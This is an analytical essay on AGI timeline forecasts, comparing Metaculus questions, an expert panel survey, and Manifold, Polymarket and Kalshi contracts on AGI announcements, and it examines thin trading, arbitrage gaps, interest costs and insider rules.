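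That makes the October figures compatible, but it doesn't prove that the crowd had thought them through. Only 357 people had answered the question about superintelligence, against about 1,900 for general AI, and the two groups may have had different views. The mismatch was also much bigger in the past. In an earlier discussion, *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, someone noticed that the forecast for general AI was 11 years after the one for weakly general AI, while superintelligence was expected only about ten months after weakly general AI. The way medians are calculated is unlikely to explain why superintelligence was forecast about ten years before general AI.

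### The record of crowds on AI questions

Neither AGI question has an answer yet, so the best available test is how well forecasters did on AI questions that do. In 2023 Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred of Metaculus examined 64 yes/no questions and 88 questions with a number or date as the answer. On the yes/no questions, the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.207, better than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. For the number and date questions, they averaged the Brier score over every possible cutoff. The community prediction scored 0.096 on these, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread its probability evenly over the allowed range.

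The crowd's forecasts beat an even spread, especially on quantities and dates, but that is a low bar. The three researchers warned that a good record across many AI questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one. An earlier study, *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, found that forecasters were overconfident and that the surprises went in both directions.

Forecasters in a Metaculus tournament on AI with prize money underestimated progress on benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker.

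Forecasters have also underestimated more recent benchmark scores, though not always. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the mathematics test FrontierMath was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%. Their forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 percentage points too low.

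The errors grew in 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but it reached 94% in September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

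The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054, but OpenAI published its solution to one 28 years before that date.

This is good evidence that forecasters have tended to expect AI's abilities to arrive later than they did. It's weaker evidence about the general question on Metaculus, because Todd scored forecasts of benchmarks and revenue, not of robots assembling model cars. Forecasters were broadly right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP and employment.

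### Why an expert panel gives 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates than Metaculus. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked its panel when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The Metaculus forecast closest in time to the survey, from June 20, was February 2033.

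The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition doesn't require a robot to build anything, but the system must outperform very good lawyers, accountants, teachers and scientists, not just pass a few tests. The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the expert median would be about 2057.

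A different definition can't account for the whole gap. The definition of "advanced AI" in the institute's 2022 tournament included a two-hour Turing test, expert knowledge, programming problems and Montezuma's Revenge, but not the model car. Hadshar considers it easier to meet than the definition in Metaculus's general question, yet the superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046, while the general date on Metaculus was 2040. People who choose to forecast AGI on Metaculus are probably more interested in AI than most people and expect more from it.

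The panel's forecasts may also have lagged behind AI progress. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. The panel also answered before the mathematical results that preceded the autumn drop on Metaculus, so its 2050 date is less current than the December 2026 Metaculus date. Even if the panel underestimated progress on software tasks, it could still be right that the last few occupations will take decades.

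## What the Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi markets say, and whether thin trading carries information

In mid-June 2026, Polymarket prices implied about a 13% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of the year, and Kalshi prices implied about 5%. Kalshi traders also gave a 73% chance that some company would announce it before 2031. These prices come from real bets, but few people bet and most bets are small. On Polymarket, a trade of less than $2 could change the last quoted price.

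### The contracts and their prices

Polymarket's contract pays if OpenAI or an official representative announces by December 31, 2026 that the company has created an AGI. Under the rules in *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, a page of trading data, the accepted sources are official information from OpenAI and "a consensus of credible reporting". Kalshi's contract, in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, pays if OpenAI announces that it has "attained AGI", and OpenAI is its only named source.

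Kalshi's contract on any company achieving AGI is stricter about how the company words its claim. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a company must state that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed "AGI" or "Artificial General Intelligence". Calling a system "AGI-level", "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" doesn't count. A private company qualifies only if at least two of the news outlets on Kalshi's list have covered it, so a trader couldn't settle the contract by founding a company and having it declare AGI.

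The table adds prices from ClearMarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* and from PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*.

| Contract | Day of reading | Chance of an announcement before each deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Polymarket | June 3, 2026 | 2027: 12% | ClearMarket |
| OpenAI, Kalshi | April 2026 | 2027: 15%; 2028: 26%; 2030: 44% | Solflare |
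| Any company, Kalshi | March 28, 2026 | April 2028: 51%; July 2028: 48%; 2029: 56%; 2030: 57%; 2031: 62% | PredictMarketCap |
| Any company, Kalshi | June 2026 | 2029: 64%; 2030: 71%; 2031: 73% | Solflare |

These prices all predate September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, declared the start of the "AGI era", according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. So they are a poor guide to the odds in December.

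Brockman declared an era, which is not the same as stating that OpenAI has achieved AGI, so his phrase alone doesn't seem to meet Kalshi's any-company rules. Polymarket's rules leave more room for argument, because Brockman is clearly an official representative and news reports can count as evidence. TechSpot reported that Brockman thinks AGI is already here.

Days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted on X that AGI had arrived. But he was responding to news about OpenAI's model, and the Kalshi contract requires a company to make the claim about itself (Duprey, 2026, *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"*). Huang had also claimed in March that AGI was here, and the contract was still trading in June.

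Most of Manifold's markets are about the technology. Its yearly series, which includes *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, describes AGI as a system that can in theory do any intellectual task a human can, including learning quickly and from experience, and requires someone to announce the system publicly. In early 2025 these markets put the chance of AGI at 14% before 2026, 47% before 2028 and 57% before 2029. *AGI When?* resolves to the year when an AI exists that can pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test. It sets the countdown clock on Manifold's AI page, although the criteria in its description were still labelled a draft in April 2025.

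### Why a company would announce AGI, or avoid the word

OpenAI used to have an unusual reason to be careful with the term "AGI". Under its original deal with Microsoft, OpenAI could stop sharing new technology once it achieved AGI, which the companies reportedly defined as a system that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They ended the AGI agreement in spring 2026, according to *Impact of the AGI Agreement Termination on Microsoft and OpenAI*, a commentary for investors.

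It's hard to tell whether this made an announcement more likely. The clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI, since that could have freed it from sharing its technology. It also gave OpenAI a reason to stay silent, because a declaration could have started a legal fight with one of its biggest investors. Both reasons are now weaker.

The stock market may matter more. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given the end of 2026 as the date for AGI. It argued that he had to deliver AGI before OpenAI's planned stock listing in 2027, because a profitable rival worth twice as much would already be public by then. This is speculation about Altman's motives, but a claim to have built AGI would help OpenAI sell its shares.

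On the other hand, a company that sells shares to the public can face lawsuits over misleading statements, and "we have achieved AGI" is a risky claim when AGI has no agreed definition. A phrase like "AGI era" gets much of the same publicity with less risk. Huang was similarly careful on an earnings call in August, saying AGI had been achieved "for many tasks", 新智元 reported. Companies therefore have good reasons to make statements that leave these contracts hard to settle.

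### The Manifold market that lost its creator

The market *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, whose creator deleted their account, had 316 traders by April 2025. Dozens of related markets used the same description, with deadlines as late as 2048.

A moderator proposed that the markets all follow *AGI When?*. Several traders objected on Manifold that this would replace the original question with an easier one, since a chatbot could pass a Turing test without being able to learn quickly from experience. Another trader thought the test would be passed too late, because AI companies train their models not to deceive people. The moderator also suggested using a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can do any job a person can do on a computer. Some liked this, but others replied that such a worker might still be unable to learn the way people do.

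The traders also disagreed about whether to cancel the markets. Cancelling would avoid an arbitrary ruling, but it would take back profits that people had made years earlier. One trader said the moderators involved should not have bets on the outcome. The moderator who made the proposal had disclosed betting heavily on NO.

People who bet on AGI before 2035 were therefore also betting on how other people would later interpret "learn quickly". This uncertainty matters much more for the later markets than for the 2026 deadline, where it mattered little because hardly anyone thought AI would meet any of the proposed definitions in time.

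The same discussion shows how easily the price moved. One user pushed the chance from 10% to 5% by betting 4,000 mana on NO, four times the 1,000 mana a new user got for free.

### One announcement at two prices

The June prices for OpenAI seem to offer a nearly risk-free profit. A trader could buy YES on Kalshi for 5 cents and NO on Polymarket for 87 cents. If both exchanges rule the same way, one of the two contracts pays $1, so the trader makes 8 cents on the 92 cents spent, or 8.7% in about six and a half months.

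The danger is that the exchanges might rule differently:

| Polymarket | Kalshi | The pair pays | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | $1 | +8 cents |
| No | No | $1 | +8 cents |
| Yes | No | nothing | −92 cents |
| No | Yes | $2 | +$1.08 |

Polymarket's rules are looser, so a split settlement is more likely to lose money than to pay double. If Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI "basically" had AGI, and newspapers reported this as an announcement, Polymarket might settle as YES while Kalshi waited for something more official. ClearMarket also notes that Polymarket's rules list several sources with no rule for resolving conflicts between them.

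If the double payout is too unlikely to matter, the trade breaks even when there is an 8% chance of a statement that would count on Polymarket but not on Kalshi. The gap between the prices could be rational if traders saw that chance as 8%, but that seems high next to a 5% chance of a clear announcement. Some of the gap probably comes from a lack of traders willing to close it.

They would have had little to gain. By June, 504 traders had traded a total of $78,000 on Polymarket's contract, and about $9,100 was available to trade against. Even 1,000 pairs at the quoted prices would have earned only $80 before fees. By comparison, The Information reported that bets on the latest OpenAI model release had reached nearly $10 million in one week in late 2025.

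A list of trades from May, *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, shows how a tiny trade can move the price in such a thin market. One user bought about 15 YES shares at 12 cents for $1.88 including fees, and soon sold them for $1.61. The new buyer paid 11 cents a share, so anyone who read the last trade as a probability would have seen OpenAI's chances fall from 12% to 11%, though all that had happened was that one user had resold some shares at a loss of 27 cents.

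### A later deadline at a lower price

On March 28, 2026, Kalshi's price for an AGI announcement by any company was 51 cents for the April 2028 deadline and 48 cents for July 2028. These prices are inconsistent, because any announcement that meets the April deadline also meets the July one.

The rules are the same for both deadlines, so a trader can exploit the mistake without the risk that the two markets will be judged by different criteria. Buying YES for July at 48 cents and NO for April at 49 cents costs 97 cents. The pair pays $1 if the announcement comes before April or doesn't come by July, and $2 if it comes in between, so the profit is at least 3 cents.

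But Kalshi's standard fee for taking an existing offer is 7% of $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the price in dollars. The fee is highest near 50 cents, at about 1.75 cents per contract. Two contracts cost 3.5 cents in fees, more than the guaranteed profit. The quoted prices may also have come from old trades rather than offers that anyone could still accept.

Small contradictions like this can therefore last, and differences of a few percentage points between deadlines are probably noise. The March figures imply a 1% chance that the first announcement comes during 2029 and a 5% chance that it comes during 2030. There's no obvious reason why 2030 should be five times as likely. By June, the same calculation gave 7% for 2029 and 2% for 2030.

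### A forecast that stood still

Manifold's copy of Metaculus's general question had an expected year of 2036.04 in April 2025 and 2036.38 in April 2026. The Metaculus median moved later by more than three years in early 2025.

Manifold's use of a mean instead of a median doesn't fully explain why its forecast barely moved. Between February and October 2025, the lower quartile of the Metaculus forecast moved later by about two years, the median by three and the upper quartile by seven. If the average date in the last quarter of the distribution had stayed the same, the mean would have moved about two years later. For the mean to stay the same, that average date would have had to move about nine years earlier, even though the last quarter now began seven years later.

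The timing weakens the comparison, since Metaculus may have made part of its jump before Manifold's April 2025 reading. The trading figures on the market's own page are better evidence. Manifold listed 23 traders and about 12,000 mana of trading in 2025, and the same figures a year later. Almost nobody had traded in between, so the price mostly reflected what a few people had thought a year or more earlier.

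The Information reported in late 2025 that Manifold traders saw even odds of AGI arriving before or after 2036. If that date came from a market's "expected" year, it was a mean reported as a median. At the start of 2025, Manifold's yearly markets had put the even-odds point at around 2028, though for a different definition of AGI.

### The cost of waiting

Traders give up interest on their money while they wait for a market to resolve, so the price can drift away from what they believe, and more so when the deadline is more distant. Suppose all traders give an event a 10% chance of happening within five years, and savings earn 4% a year. A trader would pay at most $0.10/1.04^5, or 8.2 cents, for YES and 74 cents for NO, so a YES price anywhere between about 8 and 26 cents can last because neither side is worth buying.

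Even if everyone believed the chance was 2%, the price could be as high as 19 cents. A long-dated price of 15 or 20 cents is therefore weak evidence that anyone considers the event likely.

Waiting for the payout affects high prices differently. At the same interest rate, if traders all agreed on the probability of an announcement before 2031, Kalshi's June price of 73 cents would be consistent with any probability from about 68% to 87%. For a contract with six months left, waiting shifts the price by only a cent or two, so it explains little of the gap between Kalshi's and Polymarket's prices on OpenAI.

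Kalshi reduces the problem by paying interest on open positions as well as cash, which it started doing in 2024 at about 4% a year. Polymarket has paid a similar reward, but only on selected long-running markets. Mana earns no interest on Manifold or anywhere else, but a user who ties it up until 2035 still gives up many other bets.

### Research on thin and distant markets

The evidence is mixed on whether more trading makes prices more accurate. In 2008 the finance researcher Paul Tetlock compared the prices of short-term sports and financial contracts on the exchange TradeSports with the outcomes. Prices in more liquid markets were no closer to the outcomes, and were sometimes further away. One possible reason is that liquidity consists partly of standing offers from people who are slow to react to news. Thin trading therefore doesn't necessarily make a market less accurate, but Tetlock's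 contracts ended soon and had clear results, unlike bets on AGI.

The long wait before a market resolves is a bigger concern. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen showed in 2013, using a model and a large set of transaction prices, that markets were reasonably accurate for events in the near future but biased for distant ones. Among distant events, unlikely ones were overpriced and likely ones underpriced, as expected when traders have to tie up their money for a long time.

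Cheap contracts can be overpriced on shorter horizons too. In 2025 Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan studied more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that prices became more accurate as contracts neared their close. But buyers of contracts priced below 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average. If AGI contracts resemble the rest, a price of 5 cents would correspond to a chance nearer 2% than 5%.

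Prices also differ between exchanges on popular subjects. Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang examined more than 2,500 political markets, with over $2 billion of trading, from the last five weeks of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Prices for the same outcome differed between exchanges, and opportunities to profit from the differences peaked in the final two weeks. An 8-point gap in a $78,000 market is not surprising when traders left such gaps open in election markets.

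The best argument for using these prices anyway is that the alternative is often a single pundit, who doesn't lose money for being wrong and may be selling something. In a 2004 comparison of forecasts for American football games, a play-money market and a real-money market did about equally well, and both ranked in the top 1% of nearly 2,000 individual contestants. A price of 5% or 13% is also more useful than Huang's announcements, since both at least imply that a formal declaration by OpenAI in 2026 was unlikely. But the football markets had many active traders and a result every week, while a market that hasn't traded for a year offers little more than the last trader's opinion.

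### Insiders and AI forecasters

A few executives decide whether a company announces AGI, and Kalshi's rules exclude them from the market. The rules for the any-company contract bar anyone with important non-public information, as well as employees of the organisations that Kalshi uses as sources, a list that includes "company" as well as news outlets. The Information reported that AI companies were scrambling to stop staff from betting on confidential information.

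The ban on insider trading protects other traders, who would otherwise lose money to people who had seen a press release early. It also makes the price less informative, because the people who know most can't trade. If OpenAI's board decided on Monday to announce AGI on Friday, the price might not change until Friday. The ban matters less for a deadline in 2030, since even the executives probably don't know what they will announce by then.

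Researching a small market costs more than a trader can earn from it, but AI forecasters could lower that cost. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a forecast that cites 212 sources, took five minutes and cost $8. At that price, checking a contract can be worthwhile even for a profit of $50. Preseen, a forecasting company, claimed to have multiplied its starting money on Kalshi 100,000 times, which would turn $10 into $1 million.

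*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that by November 2026, specialised AI forecasters equalled or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions. The easiest mistakes to correct are those found by spotting contradictory deadlines and comparing rules, and AI forecasters should be good at both. But they still have to pay fees and wait for their money, and they can't know how a moderator will interpret a vague rule.

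AI forecasters have also been worst at predicting progress in AI. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, which it did in September. If many AI traders share that bias, they could push a market on AI's abilities towards the same wrong price, and the extra trading would make that price look more trustworthy. AI traders may do better on announcement contracts, which depend less on progress in AI.
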